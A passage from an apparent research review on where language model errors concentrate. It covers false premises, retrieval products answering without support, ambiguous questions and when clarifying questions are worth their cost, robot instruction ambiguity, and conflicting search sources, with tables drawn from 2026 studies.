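| Misread the correct source | 49 | 3.3% |
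| Confused dates or used outdated information | 27 | 1.8% |
| Dropped a qualifier such as "proposed" | 23 | 1.5% |

The largest group of errors occurred mainly because the search didn't find the page the chatbot needed, which has little to do with ambiguity or conflicting sources. Declining to answer would still have been better than guessing.

The second group, which Suzgun and colleagues call "source divergence", looks more like source conflict. In one case, a BBC Hindi article gave the Indian share of the world's merchant mariners as 7%, while an English-language industry site gave 10–12%. The chatbot found the English site and answered 10%. But a chatbot that retrieved only one of these sources would have had no evidence of the conflict. A careful person who had read only the English page might have given the same answer.

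Other cases in this group are not disagreements between sources. Some chatbots gave a figure for crude oil imports when the question asked about total imports, but the sources for both figures could be accurate. Others couldn't find a quotation and reconstructed the speaker's likely words from background knowledge, so there may be no conflicting source.

The 123 cases where a chatbot overrode its evidence fit the definition of source conflict better, since in many of them a document contradicted what the model had learned in training. If only these cases count, source conflict accounts for roughly 8% of the errors. Adding every case of source divergence raises the figure to 41%, which is almost certainly too high. The classification is also uncertain, because all three judges agreed on only 54.5% of the errors.

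One old model, GPT-4o mini, also has a large influence on these percentages. It answered only 69.0% of the questions correctly, so it made about 43% of all the errors. The breakdown for the five stronger chatbots could be quite different.

The audit gives shares of the errors but no error rate for questions with conflicting sources, because nobody counted how many of the 2,100 questions had them. If half did, even a 41% share of the errors would show no concentration.

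Suzgun and colleagues did, however, measure rates for false premises. They changed one detail in questions about real US and Canadian news and tested each of four chatbots on 100 of the altered questions. One question credits a statistic to the Heritage Foundation when the article credits another group. The chatbots could choose "Insufficient information to answer". Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary of the audit, reports Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy.

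| Chatbot | Noticed the false premise | Chose the correct option |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

On ordinary questions, Grok 4 scored 96% and GPT-5 scored 88%. At these rates, false premises would have to appear in about one question in eight to cause half of either chatbot's errors. That share seems high for everyday news questions, although people misremember names and events. The altered questions were also written to mislead, so a typical user's mistake might be easier to catch.

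### Products and agents that decline too little or too much

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) compares three commercial products that answer questions from a customer's documents. Its test results can be used to calculate both a rate and a share. The authors are affiliated with CustomGPT.ai, which sells one of the products.

They collected one web document for each of 1,000 factual questions and loaded the same documents into every product. When they checked the documents, they found that 18 didn't contain the answer. They hadn't intended these gaps but kept them to see whether the products would decline to answer. Each product was asked every question three times, which gave it 54 chances to answer without support.

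| Product | Answered without support | Accuracy when answering | Abstained overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CustomGPT.ai | 9 of 54 (16.7%) | 97.5% | 11.1% |
| OpenAI | 12 of 54 (22.2%) | 98.0% | 3.3% |
| Gemini | 53 of 54 (98.1%) | 97.0% | 0.2% |

The products were almost equally accurate when they answered, but they differed greatly in what they did when the documents contained no answer. Gemini gave 70 wrong answers to the questions that its documents covered. If all 53 of its unsupported answers also count as errors, 1.8% of the questions accounted for 43% of its errors.

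But 33 of those 53 answers were true, because the model had learned the facts in training. If only false answers count, the share falls to 22%, which is still a strong concentration. Which figure matters more depends on the use. A true answer from any source is good enough for someone settling a pub quiz, but a law firm searching its own contracts needs the answer to come from those contracts.

For CustomGPT.ai, the same calculation gives 12% or 4%. Its more common failure was abstaining on questions that its documents covered. It did this 289 times, about four times as often as it gave a wrong or unsupported answer.

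The conflict of interest is a reason for caution, but Do Rosario and colleagues published their logs, and their own product did not get the best overall score. They also disclosed that the OpenAI and Gemini products were instructed to decline when the documents lacked an answer, while CustomGPT.ai was not. Gemini's result is more striking because it answered despite this instruction. However, the test used a Gemini Flash model with minimal reasoning, which may not represent Google's strongest systems. Eighteen questions are also too few to tell whether CustomGPT.ai or OpenAI performs better.

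Lee (2026), in *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, found a similar contrast between two systems that answer business questions by querying a database. Lee's own system, QueryProof, combines a 7-billion-parameter model with fixed rules for when to answer, ask for clarification or decline. The comparison system was a 32-billion-parameter model that received the questions directly, without those rules.

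| Type of task | Tasks | QueryProof correct | Larger model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| Ambiguous | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Unanswerable | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| Database column renamed or retired | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Forbidden action requested | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Ambiguous and unanswerable questions made up 40% of the tasks but about 57% of each system's failures (21 of 37 for QueryProof and 32 of 56 for the larger model). The systems tied on ordinary questions, so a benchmark of only ordinary questions would not have shown the difference between them.

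Although these shares match, QueryProof and the larger model tend to fail in opposite ways. In all 16 of its failures on ordinary questions, QueryProof declined or asked for a clarification it didn't need. Across the whole test, it gave 13 incorrect or unwarranted answers, while the larger model gave 49.

Lee designed the tasks, wrote the rules and labelled the answers, and acknowledges the risk of bias. Before the test, Lee found and deleted five phrases in QueryProof's vocabulary that matched all 16 ambiguous test questions and must have come from them. Knowledge of the test could still have influenced the design. The 80 tasks also came from only ten templates, and when Lee allowed for this, the overall difference between the systems was no longer statistically clear. The study usefully illustrates how two systems can fail differently, but it is weak evidence of how often either failure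 occurs elsewhere.

### Errors on questions that people find easy

If models also make many mistakes on simple, clear questions, ambiguity and missing evidence explain a smaller share of the errors. The best-known evidence that models make such mistakes comes from *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Nature, 2024), by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023, on addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical tasks such as reformatting text. They estimated how hard people would expect each question to be and asked it in 15 different wordings.

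Models did worse as the questions got harder for people, but they never became fully reliable on the easy ones. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy at the lowest difficulty level. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions, although it was almost perfect on easy science questions.

Later models also avoided fewer questions. GPT-4 almost never avoided them, and wrong answers replaced much of the earlier avoidance. Models also did not avoid hard questions much more often than easy ones, whereas a sensible person would. But Zhou and colleagues counted any reply that was not an answer as avoidance, including irrelevant text from early models that had never learned to follow instructions. Part of the decline in avoidance therefore came from a drop in irrelevant text rather than a drop in caution. The trend has not continued uniformly. In Wilcox and colleagues' Arctic test, some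 models from 2026 abstained often and others almost never.

Models still make errors on easy questions, though fewer than before. Some earlier counts were too high because the benchmarks were flawed. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) traced most of the errors on most of the older benchmarks it examined to wrong answer keys or bad questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) removed ambiguous items and checked the answers before testing 18 recent models on 544 simple prompts. A typical task is to look at a picture and count the coffee mugs with no steam rising from them.

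The prompts come in groups of four similar versions. The best five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right. On average, they had an 85.8% chance of getting all 16 answers right when they tried each version in a group four times.

That figure is lower than users might expect, but higher than it would be if errors were spread at random. A model with a 97% chance of success on every attempt, independent of the others, would get all 16 right only about 61% of the time. The errors are therefore concentrated in a minority of the groups, and most groups are very reliable.

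Failures of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers across all 18 models, although 58% of the prompts contained an image. Neither percentage applies to ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a prompt only if at least one model had failed it during development. The description "easy for people" also needs some qualification, because individual human testers answered 90.8% of the original prompts correctly, which is lower than the best models' scores on the full set.

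Small changes in wording can also cause errors. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025), GPT-5's score fell by 18.3% when it had to follow ten subtly different versions of an instruction instead of one.

Human difficulty is a useful but imperfect guide to where models will fail. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested models on Dutch word puzzles and found that they generally did better on puzzles that more people solved. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles on which all three human attempts had failed. Conversely, in the word puzzles of *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), models missed some words that people found easy, such as "data" and "papa", more than 92% of the time.

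### Other places where errors gather

Language is one of the few categories with figures for both the error rate and the share of all errors. In the news audit, the chatbots got 20.7% of the Hindi questions wrong, compared with about 9% to 11% in each of the other five languages. Hindi made up one sixth of the questions but 29% of the errors, and every chatbot did worst in Hindi. The cause was probably a search system that often returned English pages rather than poor comprehension, since the chatbots wrote Hindi fluently. Suzgun and colleagues sent all their queries from servers in the United States, which may have made this worse. The Hindi questions also included more local news.

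Errors probably also concentrate in rare or unfamiliar subjects. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) compared models with five French speakers on French trivia questions at three levels of difficulty. On the topics the models had learned least about, they stayed close to random guessing even on the beginner questions, while people did gradually worse as the questions got harder. A model can therefore lack the knowledge to answer a question that is clear, undisputed and easy for a local person.

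Irrelevant information can also cause errors on clear questions. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) added a misleading detail to problems from a graduate economics exam, which lowered accuracy by about 13 percentage points. The drop was about 21 points among problems a model had solved at least half the time without the detail, and accuracy fell most on problems the models rated as easy. This slightly complicates the RefusalBench result, because adding almost anything to a familiar problem may cause some errors, even when the problem still has one correct answer.

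Other researchers have found that errors cluster according to the reasoning a question requires or the length of the reply. On a medical genetics test where models scored near the maximum, *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found that errors were concentrated in probability calculations and in areas where scientific knowledge was changing. Unlike the news audit, it found no difference between the two languages it used. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied open models and found that larger ones start their replies with better knowledge but deteriorate more as the reply goes on, which a single error rate for a long answer would not show.

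These categories overlap, so their shares can't be added together. In the news audit, 38.5% of the Hindi errors, or about 167, were also cases where the chatbot used a related source with different details. Researchers could count these as failures in Hindi or as poor choices of source, depending on whether they study language or search. Better Hindi search might fix many of them without making the chatbot better at handling sources that disagree.

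## Ambiguous questions

An ambiguous question, like the one about *Casino Royale*, has several readings with different answers. Other questions can also lack a single obvious answer, but they call for different replies.

"Name a river in France" has one meaning and many correct answers, so a model can pick any of them, such as the Loire. "Is Leeds a big city?" also has one meaning, but it is vague because "big" has no sharp boundary, and listing possible readings would not supply one. The question about the dog's medicine is underspecified because it leaves out the dog's weight.

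One request can have several of these problems. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request about the performance of senior employees. The request is ambiguous because "senior" could refer to age, rank or length of service. If the user means age, the request is still vague because it doesn't specify how old counts as senior.

The line between ambiguity and underspecification is less clear, and many researchers use the two words interchangeably. A practical test is whether a model could give all the possible answers in a short list. It could do this for the release date of *Casino Royale*, which has two possible answers, but not for the right dose for an unspecified dog.

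### Six types of ambiguity

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, sort ambiguous questions by what the user left open.

| Type | Example | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Time | "Who was the president?" | The year |
| Identity | "Who is Ben Stone?" | Which of several characters with that name |
| Version | "Who played Annie?" | The 1982, 1999 or 2014 version |
| Scope | "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" | Whether to name a continent, a front or a battle |
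| Meaning | "What is the flower of the dead in Spanish?" | Whether to translate the phrase or name the symbolic flower |
| Place | "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?" | The country, since the US and UK dates differ |

Su and Cardie allow a question to have more than one type of ambiguity. "Who was the president?", for example, leaves out both the country and the year. Models' explanations of why a question was ambiguous cited shared names more often than people's did, and scope much less often. Models may detect more easily that two characters are called Ben Stone than that "where" could mean either Europe or a particular field.

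### AmbigQA

Much of the research on ambiguity uses AmbigQA, a dataset that Sewon Min and colleagues released in 2020. Their annotators looked for different readings of questions in Natural Questions, a collection of questions that people had typed into Google. Su and Cardie report that the team found several plausible answers for over half of the questions. For each ambiguous question, AmbigQA includes a clearer rewrite and an answer for each reading, so researchers can ask a model the same question with and without the ambiguity.

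"Over half" is probably an overestimate, because some of the rewrites change the question. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) rejected many such cases when they built a cleaner set of 100 AmbigQA questions for *What Is a Clarification?*. AmbigQA treats "Who landed the first quad jump in figure skating?" as ambiguous because one rewrite asks about the first woman, but "first" already has a single answer. It also splits a question about when and where the Winter Olympics began into two supposed readings, although the user plainly wanted both facts.

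Other faults have the opposite effect, since AmbigQA leaves out some reasonable readings. Tang and colleagues don't report how common each fault is, so the true share of ambiguous questions is unknown. A question can also be technically ambiguous even though hardly anyone asking it would mean the less common reading.

### Recognizing ambiguity without asking about it

Su and Cardie drew 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, 575 of them labelled ambiguous and 425 labelled clear. They tested six OpenAI models, the newest being GPT-4.1, plus Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two small Qwen models. These ten models were already old when the paper came out in May 2026.

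Each model first answered the questions. In a separate test, it judged whether each question was ambiguous. GPT-5 nano then read the answers from the first test and recorded whether each reply gave an answer, refused or asked a clarifying question. Su and Cardie ran everything twice, with and without Wikipedia passages that a search had retrieved for the question. These are the averages across the ten models, calculated from the published results:

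| | No retrieved text | With retrieved text |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, clear questions | 54% | 67% |
| Correct, ambiguous questions | 46% | 55% |
| Correct, rewrites of ambiguous questions | 43% | 47% |
| Judged ambiguous, ambiguous questions | 62% | 59% |
| Judged ambiguous, clear questions | 49% | 38% |
| Asked for clarification, ambiguous questions | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Asked for clarification, clear questions | 0.9% | 0.1% |

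Most of the models recognized between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge them. But Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model that asked for clarification most often, did so on only 4.9% of them. Su and Cardie describe this pattern as "knowing but not showing". Adding retrieved text raised accuracy but made the models ask for clarification even less often.

"Knowing" overstates the models' ability to recognize ambiguity, because they also called about half of the clear questions ambiguous. GPT-4o flagged 80% of the ambiguous questions and 62% of the clear ones. On average, the models flagged ambiguous questions only 12.5 percentage points more often than clear ones, an AUROC of about 0.56. Errors in AmbigQA's labels probably make both figures too low, because a model is marked wrong when it flags a real ambiguity that the annotators missed. Even so, a model that asked for clarification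 whenever it judged a question ambiguous would ask many unnecessary questions.

Claude 3.5 Haiku responded with a request for clarification slightly more often when the question was clear (5.4%) than when it was ambiguous (4.9%).

In Su and Cardie's tests, retrieved text seems to have helped models tell ambiguous questions from clear ones, while also making most models less inclined to call any question ambiguous. With retrieved text, models flagged no more of the ambiguous questions but far fewer of the clear ones. The gap between the two rates grew from 12.5 to about 21 points, and it grew for nine of the ten models. Su and Cardie conclude that retrieved text does little to help models recognize ambiguity, but they base this on the ambiguous questions alone.

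The difference in accuracy is also hard to interpret. The stronger models scored 10 to 15 points lower on ambiguous questions than on clear ones. Ambiguity does not seem to be the whole explanation, because average accuracy fell from 46% to 43% when the questions were rewritten to remove the ambiguity. The ambiguous questions may concern harder subjects, and some rewrites ask about obscure readings that few users would have intended.

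The measured error rate also depends on how answers are scored. Su and Cardie also report a lenient score, which accepts any answer that fits one of the listed readings. It raises GPT-4.1 from 53.2% to 63.5% on the ambiguous questions, only about five points below its score on the clear ones. RefusalBench is better evidence that ambiguity itself causes errors, because it added ambiguity to questions that models could already answer.

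The models rarely asked clarifying questions, but they may have acknowledged the ambiguity in other ways. A reply that gave both dates for *Casino Royale* would count as a direct answer, and so would one that said "assuming you mean the 2006 film". The prompt also asked for an answer, which discourages questions. Some of the labels are inconsistent as well. GPT-5 nano labelled 99.5% of GPT-4.1's replies to ambiguous questions as containing an answer, and almost none as containing a refusal or a clarifying question. Under the instructions it was given, it should then have classified about 99% of the replies as answers only, but it classified 91.7% that way.

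### What newer models do

Dutta and colleagues at Microsoft tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in conversations of up to ten turns. They took 1,142 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA and created a simulated user for each reading of each question, 3,649 in all. The user corrected the model if its answer didn't fit the user's reading. The user also answered any relevant question the model asked, and told the model to use its best judgment if the question was irrelevant.

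Without special instructions, both models usually chose one interpretation and answered. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.81 wrong assumptions per conversation, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.88. Dutta and colleagues then gave GPT-5.4 a plain instruction to ask whenever it detected ambiguity, and later a longer prompt refined by studying the model's mistakes.

| Instructions to GPT-5.4 | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions | Conversations with none of these |
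|---|---|---|---|---|
| None about ambiguity | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 31.8% |
| Ask when the question is ambiguous | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 24.6% |
| Refined prompt | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 39.5% |

The middle three columns are averages per conversation, and irrelevant questions near the start count for less. The plain instruction cut wrong assumptions by about two thirds, but conversations more than doubled in length. The model kept splitting one ambiguity into finer distinctions, or asked the user to confirm things it had already understood. Its final accuracy also fell, from 63.5% to 59.8%.

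The refined prompt did better, though this may be partly because Dutta and colleagues developed it on conversations from the same datasets.

The 31.8% in the first row is close to what a model would get by always guessing. With 1,142 questions and 3,649 readings, a model that gives one fixed answer to each question satisfies 31.3% of the simulated users. But this assumes every reading is equally common. In real use, far more people probably want the well-known film than the radio version, so GPT-5.4's first guess should be right more often than it is in the test. The test also gives no credit for answering every reading at once, which is often the best reply to a short factual question.

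A model can ask the user a good question and still not give a better answer. *FinInteract* (2026) tested whether models answer ambiguous financial queries better when they can question the user. Of seven recent models from different companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, only Gemini 3.5 Flash clearly improved. The others stayed about the same or got worse. Each model was tested on only 50 queries in each mode, so small changes could be due to chance.

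GPT-4o, an older model in the same study, asked questions in 99% of its conversations, and its first question usually concerned the right kind of ambiguity. But it failed to use the replies, and 87% of its errors were refusals to commit to an answer.

Tang and colleagues studied a different limit on what a model can do about ambiguity. The question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" can be answered with Sterling Holloway, for the 1967 film, or Scarlett Johansson, for the 2016 one. A model that has learned both names can give the user both, but a model that has learned only one cannot, even though the question is equally ambiguous for each.

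The researchers first asked the model a clear version of each reading ten times, and counted it as knowing the answer if it gave the expected one at least nine times. Then they gave it the ambiguous question and asked it to list every plausible answer. On the cleaned set of 100 questions, GPT-5.5 listed about 69% of the answers it had shown it knew, and about 79% of the answers it listed were in that set.

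They also tested 100 clear questions. GPT-5.5's list of answers exactly matched the reference for 84% of them, so it seldom added extra readings. Listing answers is a different task from judging whether a question is ambiguous, but this result suggests that newer models are much less likely to treat clear questions as ambiguous than the ones Su and Cardie tested.

### When the answer key leaves out a reading

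PopQA, a test of knowledge about less famous subjects, includes the question "Who is the author of *Rage*?" The answer key lists the crime novelist Jonathan Kellerman. An experimental model described in *CO-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) answered "Bob Woodward", who also wrote a book called *Rage*. The grader marked this as an error, although at least five books share the title.

The answer key should not accept only one author, but the reply is also flawed because it doesn't indicate to the user that there are other books. If the key accepted both names, the reply would be marked correct, but the model would be no better. The reply would still be a false commitment by the definitions used here.

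Faulty answer keys can also give a model too much credit. Feldman and colleagues present "Who is the author of *Smoke*?" as a success because the model's answer, Lisa Unger, matches the key, but Ivan Turgenev also wrote a novel called *Smoke*. The model answered both questions by naming one author and happened to match the key in one case.

In a sample of 100 PopQA questions, Feldman and colleagues found 45 errors and traced 32 of them to the model retrieving the wrong information. They attribute some of those 32 to ambiguous questions but don't say how many. Most of the errors may well be real mistakes rather than the result of ambiguous questions. In one example, asked who directed a film called *The Photo*, the model replied with details about a photography magazine.

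AmbigQA has similar problems, even though it was designed to record several readings of a question. Tang and colleagues found wrong answers, missing readings and rewrites that were still ambiguous. For the question of when the first *Texas Chainsaw Massacre* film was made, the answer key gave July 1974, but filming took place in July and August 1973.

When asked to list all plausible answers, GPT-5.5 had an average F1 score of 46.9% on the original AmbigQA questions and 68.5% on the cleaned set. Better answer keys probably explain much of the difference, but the questions kept after cleaning may also be easier, which could explain some of it.

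In the largest audit of this kind, *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks*, Ma, Rayeed and colleagues (2026) examined two tests in which a model must identify something in a photograph and look up a fact about it. They judged 59% of the questions in one test, E-VQA, and 47% in the other, InfoSeek, to be insufficiently specific. For example, "How big can this plant become?" could be about height or width. For a question about where an animal lives, the answer key might give "United States" and reject "North America".

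InfoSeek took its answers from the database Wikidata, but models had to find them in Wikipedia articles. For about 22% of the questions, the article did not support the answer in the key, so a model could read the right article correctly and still be marked wrong.

Ma and colleagues used language models to find and repair these faults, then tested the same systems again on the same set of items.

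| System | InfoSeek before | InfoSeek after | E-VQA before | E-VQA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki-PRF | 44.9% | 43.6% | 31.9% | 33.1% |
| ReflectiVA | 37.3% | 38.1% | 36.8% | 36.6% |
| IBA | 34.5% | 42.4% | 41.9% | 42.7% |
| EchoSight | 30.9% | 37.2% | 40.4% | 40.9% |

On InfoSeek, the repairs changed the ranking. IBA went from 2.8 points behind ReflectiVA to 4.3 points ahead, and Wiki-PRF's lead over IBA shrank from 10.4 points to 1.2. Clearer wording accounted for much of the change. When EchoSight had found the right article and only the question needed repair, its accuracy rose from 60.1% to 75.1%.

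Some of the auditors have a conflict of interest because they also created IBA, the system that gained most. But the auditors published the repaired questions, so others can check them.

The auditors flagged 59% of the questions in E-VQA, but the repairs changed each system's score by only about a point. Many questions that look ambiguous to a careful auditor may have an obvious intended reading, or the systems may fail on them for other reasons. A high rate of ambiguous questions therefore doesn't mean that a similar share of the recorded errors are correct answers.

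### When it is worth asking

A model that detects an ambiguity can respond with a clarifying question, answer every reading, or choose one reading, with or without stating the assumption. The best choice depends on how likely a guess is to be right, how serious a mistake would be, and how long the alternatives take.

Suppose a clarifying question costs the user one minute. The other costs below are invented, and all are in minutes.

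| Request | Chance the guess is wrong | Silent guess | State the assumption | Cover every reading | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release date of *Casino Royale* | 20% | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Chart of senior employees' performance | 50% | 5.0 | 2.6 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| Delete "the old draft" when there are two | 20% | 12.0 | 12.1 | 60.0 | 1.0 |

For the film, a user who doesn't notice a wrong answer loses ten minutes. A silent guess is wrong 20% of the time, so it wastes two minutes on average. Stating the assumption adds six seconds of reading, and one user in five spends another minute asking again, for an average of 18 seconds. Giving both dates takes even less time because it adds only a few words.

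The chart is different because each version takes time to produce and read, so asking first is the fastest option. If the model states its assumption instead, half of the users still have to wait five minutes for a new chart. If it makes three charts, one for each meaning of "senior", users need six minutes to go through them.

If the model guesses wrong about which draft to delete, an hour of work is lost. Stating the assumption doesn't help if the model has already deleted the file, and acting on every reading of the request would mean deleting both drafts. The case for asking is therefore strongest before an action that takes a lot of work or is hard to undo.

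The main objection to asking for clarification is that users dislike needless requests, and a model can't avoid making them unless it can tell which questions are ambiguous. Suppose a model gets 1,000 factual questions, 100 of them ambiguous, and asks for clarification whenever it judges a question ambiguous. At GPT-4o's rates in Su and Cardie's test, it would request clarification for 80 of the ambiguous questions and 557 of the clear ones. If each request takes a minute to answer, users would spend more than ten hours answering them. If each useful request saves the two minutes lost to a silent guess in the film example, users would save less than three hours in total. Answering by default is the sensible policy for a model this poor at recognizing ambiguity, at least when mistakes do little harm.

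Dutta and colleagues' results allow a similar calculation for GPT-5.4. Compared with no instruction, the plain instruction to ask prevented 0.53 wrong assumptions per conversation and added about 2.6 repeated or irrelevant questions. It is therefore worth using only if a wrong assumption is at least five times as bad as a needless question. The refined prompt prevented fewer wrong assumptions but wasted far less of the user's time, and it is worth using if a wrong assumption is at least about as bad as a needless question.

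When the task was to draw a chart from data, even the plain instruction added only about 1.6 needless questions for each wrong assumption it prevented. This makes sense because a table has a limited number of columns to confuse, while a general question can be ambiguous in many more ways. These figures come from simulated users, who never get annoyed or leave, so they don't measure how much a needless question bothers a real person.

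Tang and colleagues propose that a model should abstain if it has no valid answer, answer if it has one, and ask the user to clarify if it has several. This rule avoids pointless questions, such as asking which *Jungle Book* the user means when the model can answer for only one. But a model may be able to identify both films but give the cast of only one. In that case, it should name the film it is answering for, or the user may attribute the role to the wrong actor.

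### Robots that pick an object and act

If there are several wooden blocks, a robot told to "move the wooden block to the edge of the table" can't act on every reading, so it has to pick a block or ask. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) tested how models that plan a robot's actions handle such instructions. They gave six models 1,250 photographs with 6,069 instructions that a robot should not simply carry out. Of these instructions, 420 fitted more than one object in the picture.

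The models abstained on an average of 2.6% of the 420 ambiguous instructions, the lowest rate for any of the eight types of problem in the test. GPT-5.4 never abstained on them, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, abstained on 6%. When an instruction mentioned an object that wasn't in the picture, the models abstained 41.3% of the time, probably because a missing object is easier to notice than an extra one.

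Some of these guesses may be harmless. One instruction is to pick up the red bowl when there are two. If the bowls are identical, the user may be happy with either, which would make the instruction more like "name a river in France" than an ambiguous question. But the choice matters if one bowl holds somebody's lunch. Yeke and colleagues expect the robot to abstain in both cases.

The prompt also encouraged action, since it instructed each model to respond as a robot attempting to complete the task and didn't mention the option of declining. When Yeke and colleagues added a policy that explicitly allowed abstention, GPT-5.4 Mini's abstention rate across all types of problem rose from 15.4% to 88.3%, and that of Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, an embodied planning model, rose from 18.2% to 90.8%. But every instruction in the test called for abstention, so a robot that refused everything would have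 scored 100%.

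## Conflicting sources

The right reply to conflicting sources depends on why they disagree. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) sorts the results of a search into five categories, each with its own expected reply.

| Category | Example | Expected reply |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When the *Titanic* set sail: "10 April 1912" on one page, "April 1912" on another | Answer directly, without hedging |
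| Complementary information | What "CI" means in police work: confidential informant or circle inspector | Combine the answers, without presenting them as a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or research findings | Whether fasting helps people with diabetes | Summarize each side neutrally |
| Outdated information | How many countries recognize same-sex marriage: 35, 37 or 38 | Give the most recent figure |
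| Misinformation | When season 5 of *Prison Break* came out: 4 April or 30 May 2017 | Give the correct date and ignore the wrong page |

The annotators separated complementary information from conflicting opinions by asking whether one person could accept all the answers at once. A person can accept that "CI" has two meanings, but not that fasting is both good and bad for the same patient. Answers about two things that share a name therefore count as complementary, and the problem is that the question is ambiguous. Some apparent conflicts disappear on a closer reading. For "When did Toyota first come?", Google's short extracts gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, but the full articles tied the dates to different events in the company's history.

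Sources that differ only in detail, as with the *Titanic*, do not conflict. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction in its instructions for judging search agents (models that run their own searches). It uses the term "source blending" for the opposite mistake of merging contradictory sources into one conclusion without mentioning the disagreement.

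"Misinformation" here includes honest mistakes. For example, the page with the wrong *Prison Break* date gave the day the season ended. Cattan and colleagues count a reply that gives both dates as a failure, which is reasonable when the other results show which date is correct. It would be a bad standard for the bridge with two opening years, where there is no reason to trust one page over the other. None of the five categories really fits that case.

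The categories are also limited to disagreements among documents. When a document contradicts the model's knowledge, a good reply gives both answers, identifies the source of each, and explains which is more likely to be right.

### Can models recognize the type of conflict?

Cattan and colleagues collected 458 questions from existing datasets, with an average of 9.2 Google results for each. Two annotators with linguistic training independently labelled every question and settled their differences, and a third reviewed the result. They found no conflict for 161 questions, complementary information for 115, conflicting opinions for 115, outdated information for 62 and misinformation for five. The researchers chose questions likely to produce conflicts, so these counts don't show how often conflicts occur in ordinary searches.

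Five models then tried to identify the category. Qwen 2.5 72B did worst, at 53.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, at 65.3%. A program that always chose "no conflict" would have scored 35%.

In a second test, the models wrote answers with citations. Another model judged whether each answer followed the expected behaviour for its category, and this judge agreed with people on 89% of a sample of 100. These are averages over the five models, with Gemini 2.5 Flash counted both with and without extended reasoning:

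| What the model had | Followed the expected behaviour | Included the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | 64% | 90% |
| Search results and its own guess at the category | 74% | 89% |
| Search results and the annotators' category | 89% | 89% |

The right-hand column covers only the 228 questions with a single correct answer. Telling the models the category improved their behaviour by about 24 points but did not make them more likely to include the right fact, so the gain came from how they presented their answers. For Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning, roughly 60% of the gain came from questions of opinion, where it gave a balanced summary 36.2% of the time without being told the category and 87.9% when told. On outdated and false information, it improved only from 74.2% to 80.3%.

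*Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test in October 2026 on 406 of the questions, using the stored search results. Gemini 3.8 Flash identified the category 70.0% of the time, up from 61.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Letting the newer model reason for longer lowered its score to 66.7%. Progress on this task has been slow by the field's standards, although some of the remaining errors may be disagreements about labels, because the boundaries between categories are subtle.

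Giving the model the correct category also helped much less in the retest. Cattan and colleagues reported a rise from 65.7% to 88.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Khatri and colleagues, using the same model to write the answers, got a rise from 87.9% to 95.3%, probably because their judge was more lenient. With a different judge, the rise was from 91.1% to 96.8%, and the model's own guesses at the category no longer helped. They also gave the model a description of the expected behaviour along with the category, so part of the gain comes from following instructions. The correct category does seem to help, but the evidence for a 24-point effect is weak.

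The original set had few false pages, so Khatri and colleagues made more. They took 96 questions without a conflict and rewrote one page in each set of results to give a plausible wrong answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled 52.1% of the altered sets and 3.1% of the unaltered ones as misinformation. It labelled 28% of the altered sets "no conflict", so it either missed the false page or dismissed it as unimportant.

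Conflicts between research findings can be even harder, because resolving them can mean weighing a result in cell cultures against a trial in patients. In *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (2026), leading models passed 85% to 95% of the items where the studies were compatible, but matched the experts' main conclusion only 4% to 34% of the time when the studies substantively disagreed. Some of these mismatches were not plain errors, since the stronger models tended to reach conclusions that some of the evidence supported but that the experts would have given less weight.

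### Why no fixed rule can be right

A developer could try to avoid these judgments by adopting a rule, such as "always trust the document". Let c be the chance that a document is right and m the chance that the model is right from memory, and suppose their errors are independent. The document alone is right with probability c(1 − m), and the model alone is right with probability m(1 − c). If they disagree and exactly one of them is right, then

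P(document is right) = c(1 − m) / [c(1 − m) + m(1 − c)]

Here are the results for 100 questions when documents are 80% reliable and the model is either 60% or 95% reliable:

| | m = 0.6 | m = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 48 | 76 |
| Only the document right | 32 | 4 |
| Only the model right | 12 | 19 |
| Both wrong | 8 | 1 |
| Chance that the document is right when exactly one is | 32/44 = 73% | 4/23 = 17% |

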